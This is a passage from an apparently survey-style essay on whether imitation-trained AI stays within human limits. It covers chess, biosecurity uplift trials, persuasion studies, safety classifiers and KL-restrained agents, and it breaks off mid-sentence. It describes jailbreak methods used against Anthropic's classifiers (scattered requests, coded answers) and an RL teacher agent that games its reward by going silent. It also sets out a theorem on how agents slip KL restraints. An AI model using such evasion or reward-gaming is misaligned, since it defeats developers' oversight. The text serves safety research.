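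More recent chess models do not show how far the effect extends. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained an imitator on 1.07 billion games by players rated 1800 and above. When it always played its top choice, it reached 1837 on a scale based on Stockfish. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised a version of it to 1890. These figures cannot be compared with the players' Lichess ratings because the scales differ. A test of the effect would also need to cap the ratings of the players in the training data, and this study set only a minimum.

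### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can outperform everyone in its training data, one of which is removing mistakes. They tested all three on invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with a different set of correct and incorrect beliefs, wrote the training texts.

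When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, a model that always gave its most likely answer got more than 80% right. At a temperature of 1, models in this experiment were about as accurate as the experts, consistent with the chess results.

An imitator can also outscore the people it imitates when they mostly write about what they know, even without a change in sampling temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On an exam with equal numbers of both, each would score 50%. But if the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal answers in the training data and the doctor wrote 90% of the medical ones, an imitator that samples from those answers would be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

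Zhang and colleagues' proof does not apply here, because the expert who answers is no longer chosen at random. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well each expert does on a question and g is the probability that this expert is the one who wrote about it. In other words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who answers it.

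The 82% also depends on asking each question separately. Suppose the imitator had learned from complete exam papers, each by one person, and wrote its own paper as one continuous text. Its first few answers would suggest whether a lawyer or a doctor was writing, and an accurate imitator would then keep to that person's strengths and weaknesses, scoring about 50% on average. If an operator instead started a new conversation for every question, each answer would be one a human could give, but neither expert could have given the whole set.

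In their third experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first necessary fact and another knew the second. Naming the birthplace of a book's author, for instance, requires knowing who wrote the book and where that person was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. Each step was then a fact that at least one expert knew, and only the combination was new.

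*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to systems that learn from almost everything people have written. Such a system could plan with broader knowledge than any one person has, and could add fast search, software tools and many copies of itself. These additions go beyond imitation in the narrow sense, but each of the system's actions might still look ordinary.

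### Should the limit apply to a step, a message or a whole plan?

So far, an output has been a single move or answer. If it is a whole game, proof or plan, a limit on outputs again rules something out, because some long outputs are beyond any human. Monroe and colleagues rate the strongest human players at roughly 3000. A beginner could make each individual move in a 100-game match that decisively beats such players, but no human could produce the whole match. Likewise, each line of a proof may follow from earlier lines by a rule that a student could apply, even if no mathematician who looked for the proof has found it.

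The safety arguments already described depend on these longer units. The claim that people cannot write a working takeover plan is about the complete plan, since people write all of its sentences in other contexts. Cohen and Hutter's main argument is about an even longer unit, a course of action that ends in total control. In their work on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues also start by wanting events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator "had been acting the whole time".

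A long task can be beyond human ability because it requires too many steps without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For every move, the system collected at least three answers from a language model and chose among them by vote, and it finished without an error. A person could make any one of these moves, but someone who slipped once in 10,000 moves and never corrected a mistake would have practically no chance of finishing. The experiment is evidence about voting rather than pure imitators, but it shows how much small improvements at each step can matter over a long task.

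The longer the unit of output, the fewer examples there are of what people produce. Badanin's archive contains 71.1 billion moves, or about 36 million on average for each of the 1,968 possible moves. But even with only five plausible choices at each turn, there would be 1.2 billion ways to play the first 13 moves, counting both players, which is more than the number of games in the archive. Zhang and colleagues found that after move 16 and until the endgame, most positions in their data occurred only once.

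Something missing from the record may be beyond human ability, or it may just be something that nobody in the record happened to do. If an event never occurs in N independent examples, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N. Showing that the probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million examples. Chess archives are large enough for some of these questions, but nobody has three million records of ten-year business strategies or attempts to seize a country.

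Applying a human limit to single messages is a compromise between applying it to letters and applying it to whole plans. A limit on whole emails excludes more than a limit on letters, and people have written enough emails for researchers to learn a good deal about what an email can contain. But thousands of unremarkable emails might still add up to a plan that nobody could write in one document. Claims about which whole plans are humanly possible have to rest mostly on what we know about human abilities, because we have too few records of past plans.

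*Conditioning Predictive Models* sets the ceiling at the ability of any conceivable human. That limit is plausible for one document that one person is supposed to have written. It is less clear for a project that an operator assembles from thousands of separate predictions, because no single human, real or conceivable, has to be able to write them all.

### The unit also changes what low temperature does

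Low temperature makes likely outputs more likely, but the result depends on whether the program applies it to characters, moves or whole texts. Suppose 40% of players capture with the queen, and the other 60% move a knight, split evenly among six knight moves. The queen capture is the most common move. But standard chess notation puts the piece's letter first, so a model that writes one character at a time and always picks the most likely one would start with N for knight and end up with a move that only 10% of players chose.

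The models in Zhang and colleagues' chess experiments wrote moves character by character, so sampling at low temperature only approximated a vote on moves. The same problem arises in ordinary text. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) notes that low temperature adjusts the odds of the next word without accounting for how that word affects the probability of what follows.

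*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes raising the probabilities of complete texts to a power α instead. With α = 2, the queen capture in the example gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the six knight moves together get 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so the program would choose the queen capture 73% of the time. Applying the same power to the first letter alone would give the queen only 31%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, constructs a similar reversal with two-word texts. In practice, finding the most likely long texts is hard. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* reports that existing methods do not sample accurately from Karan and Du's distribution with a realistic amount of computing.

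### Is a system at low temperature still an imitator?

A chess model that always plays the most common human move can be trained purely by imitation, with no reward for winning, but it does not choose moves with the same probabilities as humans. In the original example, where people play the most common move 40% of the time, the KL divergence of the imitator from the human players is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92 per move and 37 over 40 moves. The divergence of the human players from the imitator is infinite, because people often play moves that the imitator never plays.

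A judge who knew the players' habits could tell the two apart 80% of the time from a single move, and almost always from a full game. Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator is hard to distinguish from a human. That is false of this system, so their argument as it stands does not cover it. This gap matters in practice because people commonly run language models at low temperature, according to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling*.

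An imitator that matches people's probabilities at every move also matches them over the whole game, because the probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given everything that came before. It therefore plays 40 perfect moves in a row exactly as rarely as people do. Choosing only moves that people would play with some minimum probability doesn't guarantee this.

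One could still say that the low-temperature system imitates a different demonstrator, a crowd that votes on every move. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with a beginner playing in an auditorium full of weak players who shout suggestions. If he always follows the most popular one, he will probably play better than any of them. People could really do this, so the audience as a group could play better than any member could alone. Similarly, whether a low-temperature imitator exceeds human ability depends on whether we compare it with people acting separately or with people who can organise a vote.

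## Does harm lie in what is written or in what it responds to?

Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous almost regardless of the question they answer. "Payment approved" is harmless after a real invoice but gives money to a thief after a forged one. Let h(x, y) be the harm that follows when a system receives input x and gives output y. If an output does the same harm after every input, we can write its harm as h(y). This is nearly true of weapon instructions, but the harm of an approval also depends on x.

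How well a filter can work by reading only outputs depends on whether the harm depends on the input. Suppose one payment approval in 100 responds to a forged invoice. A filter that sees only "payment approved" has to treat all 100 approvals alike, so it either blocks 99 good payments or lets the fraudulent one through. More training would not help, because the words are identical. Weapon instructions in plain language don't pose this problem, because a knowledgeable reader can recognise them without seeing the request.

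An imitator that keeps to human outputs can still cause some harms of the form h(y). People can write weapon instructions, and some have, so an imitator can produce them without leaving the range of human outputs. Relying on that range for safety therefore requires a further argument that texts people can already write do little additional harm.

### The argument from available content

The argument is that a machine adds little by writing something a person could write, because anybody who wants it can already get it from a website, a textbook or an expert. This argument has some merit. For example, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that progress in genetic sequencing has made recipes for biological agents widely available.

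It doesn't follow from "a person could write it" that anybody can get it. A text that a person could write may be on the first page of search results, its content may be known only to a few dozen specialists, or nobody may have written it yet. A virologist who could explain to a stranger how to make a dangerous virus will usually decline, so what the stranger can get depends on the virologist's disposition as well as her ability. An imitator with the virologist's knowledge but not her reluctance would give answers that she could write but would usually withhold.

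AI developers use a version of the argument when they decide whether to release a model. They ask how much the model adds to what people already have, which they call its marginal risk. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, some with help from its new model, Beam, and others with an existing model, Kimi K3. It scored the plans against a list of 14 things a successful protocol should contain, and the Beam group did worse. The trial was small, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

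The baseline also matters. Reflection measured what Beam adds beyond Kimi K3, not what either model adds beyond a library. If every developer compared its new model with the last one released, many small increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison would reveal.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that several controlled studies have found little evidence that general-purpose models add much to what people can already do with the internet. Most public studies with human participants tested written plans or searches for information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people who had to do the laboratory work themselves.

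The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters developers use to block dangerous answers. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

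The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The other results leaned the opposite way. The model group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, with the clearest difference in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059). When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a success rate about a quarter lower to one more than twice as high.

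The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Its design assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants were also given a laboratory and materials, did a simplified version of some of the work, and were not asked to join the steps into a single project. The models date from mid-2025, so the result may understate what newer ones can do.

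The argument from available content, that a model adds little because the internet already holds the answers, also probably doesn't explain why the models failed. 93% of the internet group failed even though they had access to the published material. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", Hindustan Times reported.

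A later reading of the participants' transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It found that incorrect advice was frequent, so a lack of tacit knowledge (practical know-how from hands-on experience), a common explanation for novices' failures, was not the only barrier. Because the advice was often wrong, the trial is weak evidence of how much correct advice would help. The paper also reports that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection in any case, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

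Models have helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts who used the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The questions had known answers, so a person could have given any of the correct answers. Yet novices who searched for themselves found them far less often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human-level content is already within everyone's reach.

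None of these models learned purely by imitation, so the results are much better evidence of what human-level content can do for a reader than of what a pure imitator would write.

### What speed and volume add

Sound arguments about tax policy are easy to find, and many people can write one. If availability were all that mattered, a machine that writes such arguments should change very little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI models against expert persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

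In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best in each expert group could win up to £1,000. This is how far they moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the models did:

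| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. The last lead in the table comes from a comparison within one experiment, and the lead before coaching, calculated the same way, was 6.0 points.

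In the most informative condition, Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. With them, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% range of −1.7 to 1.6), and the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well (75%), and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

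At equal length and speed, the models were about as persuasive as well-prepared people. Without those limits they won by delivering more content, and nothing in the result requires that content to be beyond human ability. At the debaters' pace, one 294-word reply would take nearly nine minutes and six would take over 50, but the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

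Whether such a reply counts as a non-human output depends on whether timing is part of the output. A person could write 294 relevant words about tax policy, but not in less than a second. Someone who checked the transcripts without the timestamps would see only ordinary text.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

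These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. The participants were paid volunteers who talked by text with strangers, so a friend or a canvasser at the door might do better against a machine than these persuaders did.

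Persuasion is not harmful in itself, since it can serve a charity or a swindler. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that scams and disinformation campaigns have always needed people to run them, which has limited their size. A system that writes ordinary messages removes that limit, even if each message does almost no harm and many people could have written it.

### A story that turns on its prompt

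Some safety researchers have included the input in their definition of failure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a story-writing system that would never injure a character. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model received three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, then judged whether that sentence was safe to use.

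A continuation failed if it added a new injury or revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than a reader would have expected. The same sentence could therefore fail after one prompt and pass after another. In one excerpt, a character is told to look at his hand and asks what about it. The continuation, "It's your only one!", mentions no injury and implies that he has lost a hand only when read with the prompt. An early version of the classifier let it through.

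The researchers paid people to find failures like this and trained the classifier on them. Afterwards, contractors could still find new failures, but they needed 26 minutes on average with a special editing tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The researchers could not tell whether the training made ordinary use safer, because every version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 ordinary excerpts. At that level of strictness, the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

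The model that wrote the stories was close to a pure imitator. It had learned to predict text, including a large archive of fan fiction, and the project used no reinforcement learning to improve it. People who write fan fiction injure their characters fairly often, so a good imitator should too. Most of the failures the project set out to prevent were therefore things a human could have written in response to the same prompt. Harm can depend on the input even when the response is what a human would have written.

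### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

The AI company Anthropic later used the same basic design, a separate classifier that blocks a model's bad outputs, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checked what the user sent and another checked what the model wrote, but neither judged an answer together with the question.

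*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the gap this left. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking material. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which can look innocent to anyone who has not seen the request. Anthropic's researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation before it.

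They then paid people to attack both systems. An attack counted as a serious failure if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |

The paper gives the improvement as 2.2-fold, although its own rates come to 2.1. The counts are too small to establish the improvement firmly. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable and each attempt equally likely to succeed, the exchange classifier's share of the attempts would still have had about a one-in-four chance of containing two or fewer of the 15 failures.

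The two systems also differed in more than what the classifier could read. They protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues do not think this mattered much. The exchange classifier was also larger than the old output classifier and made the system about 50% more expensive to run, so some of the gain may come from its size. The argument for showing the classifier the conversation is stronger than the measured evidence. If an answer is in code and the key is in the question, a classifier that never sees the question may be unable to read the answer.

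Anthropic later reduced the extra computation by using a lightweight check on the model's internal activity to select suspicious exchanges for the larger classifier. Attackers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts against this version. Anthropic's own summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports about 1% additional computation.

Weapon instructions are the standard example of harm that depends only on the output, h(y), yet the classifier needed the input x to detect them. The harm depends on what the output means, and the meaning of coded text can depend on the input. Instructions in plain language mean the same thing whatever the input, but an attacker has good reason to avoid plain language.

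### Which harms can each limit prevent?

Neither Redwood nor Anthropic defined failure as a departure from human behaviour. They wrote down what they wanted to prevent and trained classifiers to recognise it. An imitator that stays within the human range gives a different kind of protection, and how much it gives depends on the harm:

| Harm | Would keeping to human outputs prevent it? | Would keeping to human responses prevent it? |
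|---|---|---|
| A working weapon design that nobody could devise | Yes | Yes |
| Weapon instructions that specialists could write | No | Only if the people copied would refuse the request |
| Approval of an invoice that the clerk would recognise as forged | No | Yes |
| Approval of a forgery that would fool the clerk | No | No |
| A new injury in a fan-fiction story | No | No, since the authors write them |
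| A flood of ordinary persuasive messages | Only if the limit covers speed and number | Only if the limit covers speed and number |

Even h(x, y) does not fully describe the case of the forgery that fools the clerk. If a forged invoice looks exactly like a real one, the input is the same in both cases, and the harm depends on a fact outside the input. A faithful imitator would approve the invoice, as the clerk would. An office could reduce this risk by giving the clerk or the imitator more information, such as the supplier's bank records, but not by making the imitation more accurate.

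Whether an imitator would give a stranger instructions for making a weapon depends a lot on whom it copies. An imitator of one careful virologist would refuse, because she would, but an imitator of everyone who writes online might sometimes answer, because some of those people would.

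## Why does training on human examples leave responses to unfamiliar inputs open?

An imitator of a careful virologist will reliably refuse a dangerous request only if it has learned that she would. It is trained on her records, which show how she answered the requests people sent her. If a new request resembles none of those, the imitator has no example to follow but must still produce a response.

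Let D(x) be the proportion of the training data in which the input is x. With plenty of data, next-word prediction looks for the policy π that minimises

L(π) = Σ_x D(x) · KL(π_H(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)),

apart from a constant that no choice of π can change. Behavioural cloning with the same scoring rule does likewise. Training multiplies the KL divergence for each input by D(x), so an input that never occurs adds nothing to the loss, whatever the imitator would do with it.

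Suppose every invoice in the clerk's log is in euros. One imitator learns to refuse dollar invoices and another learns to approve them. If they treat euro invoices identically, they have the same training loss, and more data from the same office would not distinguish them. "Approve" and "refuse" both appear many times in the log, so both imitators meet the output standard for invoices in any currency, and they can go wrong only by giving one of those answers to an invoice where no human would give it.

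Rare inputs add very little to the training loss. Suppose one request in ten million is of a type that the clerk always refuses but the imitator refuses only once in a thousand times. This adds 10⁻⁷ × log 1,000, or about 0.0000007, to the loss. *SequenceMatch* (2023), which proposes a different way to train language models, describes their behaviour outside the training distribution as "essentially undetermined" for this reason.

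### Three models with the same score

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated the problem with a two-letter language whose sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Every sentence obeys two rules: it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The researchers trained a small language model on such sentences, then gave it openings that break the second rule, such as "abaa", to see whether it would still obey the first, for instance by adding "bb" to make three of each letter.

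It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers also trained a model with extra examples that encouraged it to balance the letters after these impossible openings, and another with examples that discouraged this. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary sentences but differed widely on the impossible ones.

An untrained model never balanced the letters, so ordinary training did teach the model something about openings it had never seen. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Cohen and Hutter rely on similar tendencies in their informal argument for the safety of imitators, where they predict that training will favour simple, humanlike explanations. Inductive biases often help, but we cannot tell from the training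 loss whether they have helped with a particular unfamiliar input.

The openings in this experiment had a probability of exactly zero, whereas almost any text has some tiny chance of appearing on the internet. Reizinger and colleagues prove that this makes little practical difference, using the case of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, some model within that divergence of a capable one gives the wrong answer when its input contains a long enough set of examples. Any particular long input is so rare that failing on it barely increases the divergence.

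### Why the answer is often fluent anyway

Even when language models have no relevant training for a prompt, they often produce good prose rather than gibberish, because their own words become part of their input.

Suppose somebody pastes a page of corrupted data into an imitator that writes letters, and its reply happens to begin with "Thank you for your". The input now consists of the page and those four words. It is still unlike anything in the training data, but its last four words are familiar. People usually continue them with "letter", "interest" or "patience", and whichever word the imitator picks makes the next one easier to predict. After two sentences, it can rely mostly on its own ordinary prose. The result may be a good letter, though nothing in the training data showed that a person would write one in reply to corrupted data.

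On unfamiliar inputs, this makes the imitator more likely to give a human output where no human would give it than to produce an output no human would produce. It also makes these misplaced outputs harder to notice, because fluency doesn't show that the imitator has seen similar inputs.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that low training loss can guarantee a degree of fluency. If a model's loss is low enough, no recurrent neural network (a network that reads text one word at a time) below a certain size can reliably distinguish the model's passages of a given length from the training text. This guarantee covers only text that starts as the training documents do, so it does not extend to the page of corrupted data.

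### One mistake can lead to more

An imitator's own actions can also make its inputs less familiar. A driver who stays in the middle of the road leaves no record of how to get back from the edge. If an imitator of that driver drifts to the edge, it has no example to follow and may drift further.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, discuss a classic result on this problem, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is still in situations the demonstrator would meet. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. A mistake at step t of a T-step task then spoils up to T − t + 1 actions, so the expected number of wrong actions is at most

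ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and the task has 1,000 steps. If mistakes did not affect one another, the imitator would make 0.1 mistakes on average, but the T²ε bound allows 100. Ross and Bagnell showed that errors can actually grow with the square of the task's length, even in a world with only three states.

Foster and colleagues studied behavioural cloning with the loss that language models use. They found that if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of recorded runs needed grows in proportion to T, not T². This result assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among those the imitator can learn, and that the same policy applies at every step. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators of another program did no worse on longer tasks, though the results for language were less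 clear.

People do not always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators vary in this way, growth with T² is unavoidable in general, although growth proportional to T is possible under a condition similar to being able to recover from any single mistake.

These theorems limit the average loss over many runs, and they assume that the loss in any one run has a maximum and that the task restarts after each run. In their work on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues point out that a sales representative cannot restart a relationship with a client after a bad email. A small average loss is also not very reassuring if the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

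### The direction of the KL divergence

Another weakness comes from how training treats things that people never do. KL(P ‖ Q) averages the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's over outputs drawn from P, so it matters which distribution comes first. If the clerk never approves a certain kind of forged invoice and the imitator approves it 1% of the time, then

KL(clerk ‖ imitator) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01,

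KL(imitator ‖ clerk) = ∞.

Training keeps KL(human ‖ imitator) small because the records show what people did, and developers can check the probability the imitator assigns to those actions. To compute KL(imitator ‖ human), they would need to know how likely a person would be to do each thing the imitator does, including things nobody in the records did.

An imitator that gives zero probability to something a person then does gets an infinite loss. Giving a 1% probability to something people never do adds only about 0.01 to the loss. Training therefore encourages an imitator to keep small probabilities on many actions it has too little evidence to rule out.

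Minimising KL(imitator ‖ human) would rule those actions out, but it can have perverse results of its own. In *Against mimicry*, an essay from his AI control blog on Arbital, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks blocks slowly, so KL(robot ‖ human) is infinite if the robot ever does. If the robot fails every time, the divergence is only log(1/0.05), or about 3. By this measure, the robot imitates the person best by always failing, even though the user wants it to stack the blocks slowly.

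The direction becomes a safety problem when developers use an imitator to restrain a reinforcement learning agent. They want the agent to stay close to trusted people, but they can only measure its distance from a base model that imitates those people. If this were an ordinary distance, an agent close to the base model would also be fairly close to the people the model imitates closely, just as two towns that are each a mile from a third are at most two miles apart.

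The KL divergence does not have this property, called the triangle inequality. Suppose the base model approves the forged invoices 1% of the time and the agent copies it exactly. The agent's divergence from the base model is zero, and the clerk's is about 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the clerk is infinite. Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on reinforcement learning, prove that this can happen however close the agent and the clerk are to the base model.

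A reward can then amplify the imitator's small mistake. An agent that always approved the forged invoices would diverge from the base model by log(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). More generally, an agent allowed to diverge by b nats can do with certainty anything the base model would do with probability e^(−b).

Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting total variation distance, which measures the difference between probabilities instead of their ratio, but found it worse for this purpose. Under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, even if the base model copies the trusted people perfectly. A limit on the KL divergence from a perfect copy would at least give zero probability to any action those people would never take.

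### How a simple event can release an agent

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of how trusted people behave. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts what the people do, and uses the weighted average of the programs' predictions as its own. This method, Solomonoff induction, needs unlimited computing power.

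For any program that predicts the people well, and any event E that has never happened, a slightly longer program can make the same predictions until E occurs and then predict whatever would earn close to the highest possible reward. If this takes Δ extra bits, the longer program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Because the two programs' predictions are identical until E occurs, no amount of data from before E can change the ratio between their weights.

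Every program has such a variant. When E finally happens, at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts high-reward behaviour. An agent that adopts this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, no matter how long it continues. The number of extra bits is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d.

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the reward to maximise, v is the target the agent has to beat, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. If Δ were 20, the divergence would be at most 20 bits (about 14 nats), and the imitator would give the high-reward behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million.

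This formula includes neither how safely the trusted people behave nor the amount of training data. More data helps only because the simple events will already have happened, so any event that has yet to happen takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

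The theorem shows that if near-maximal reward is dangerous, dangerous policies can fit within a modest KL budget. It does not show that training will find them or that a pure imitator is likely to behave this way. An imitator that samples from its predictions gives the reward-seeking explanation only the small weight that the evidence supports, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can choose that explanation because it leads to more reward.

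### A teacher who stops answering

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

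The researchers could not find a size for the usual KL penalty that both let the agent learn and kept restraining it, so they built a fixed limit into the network, either 10 or 20 nats of total KL divergence over the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

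The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and many empty replies could fit in one conversation. Silence was improbable at first, so the first few empty replies used up much of the KL divergence the agents were allowed from the base model. After that, further silence was likely under the base model, so staying quiet added very little divergence. The 20-nat agent had enough left to also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for even more rewards. The 10-nat agent did not, and it was less successful at keeping the student silent.

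The researchers asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. These are the percentages of comparisons won by the agent named first, with 95% margins of error between 2.2 and 5.1 percentage points:

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
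| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the 20-nat agents fell silent in a larger share of their turns, and the 10-nat agents in about the same share. The lower average divergence per token did not make the agents behave more normally, because they had more time to benefit from a switch they had already used divergence to make. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers watch the total divergence.

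A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would show in about one of every 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the base model gave this behaviour a higher probability than it has among real teachers. They did not measure how often real teachers behave this way, so this part of the argument is a guess.

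Silence is a human output, and a teacher might leave one remark unanswered, but endless silence towards a distressed student is not a human response. The base model rarely behaved like this by itself. Imitation left the behaviour possible, and reinforcement learning with a badly chosen reward led the model to it.

The experiment shows that an agent can move a base model into a simple pattern for a one-time penalty and then stay there with little further penalty. It does not confirm the whole theorem, since the proof requires behavior that is simple because it earns a high reward, and the agents' silence was not simple for that reason.

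In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to make large mistakes. The reader suggested checking whether an agent's writing looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the conversation. A summary such as "The teacher ignored the student for an hour" would look odd even if every empty line had become easy to predict. The reader added that nobody had tested whether such summaries would be improbable under the model.

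### What a guarantee requires

To keep rare events rare, an imitator must not give any action much *more* probability than people do. Suppose that after every possible history h, each action a satisfies

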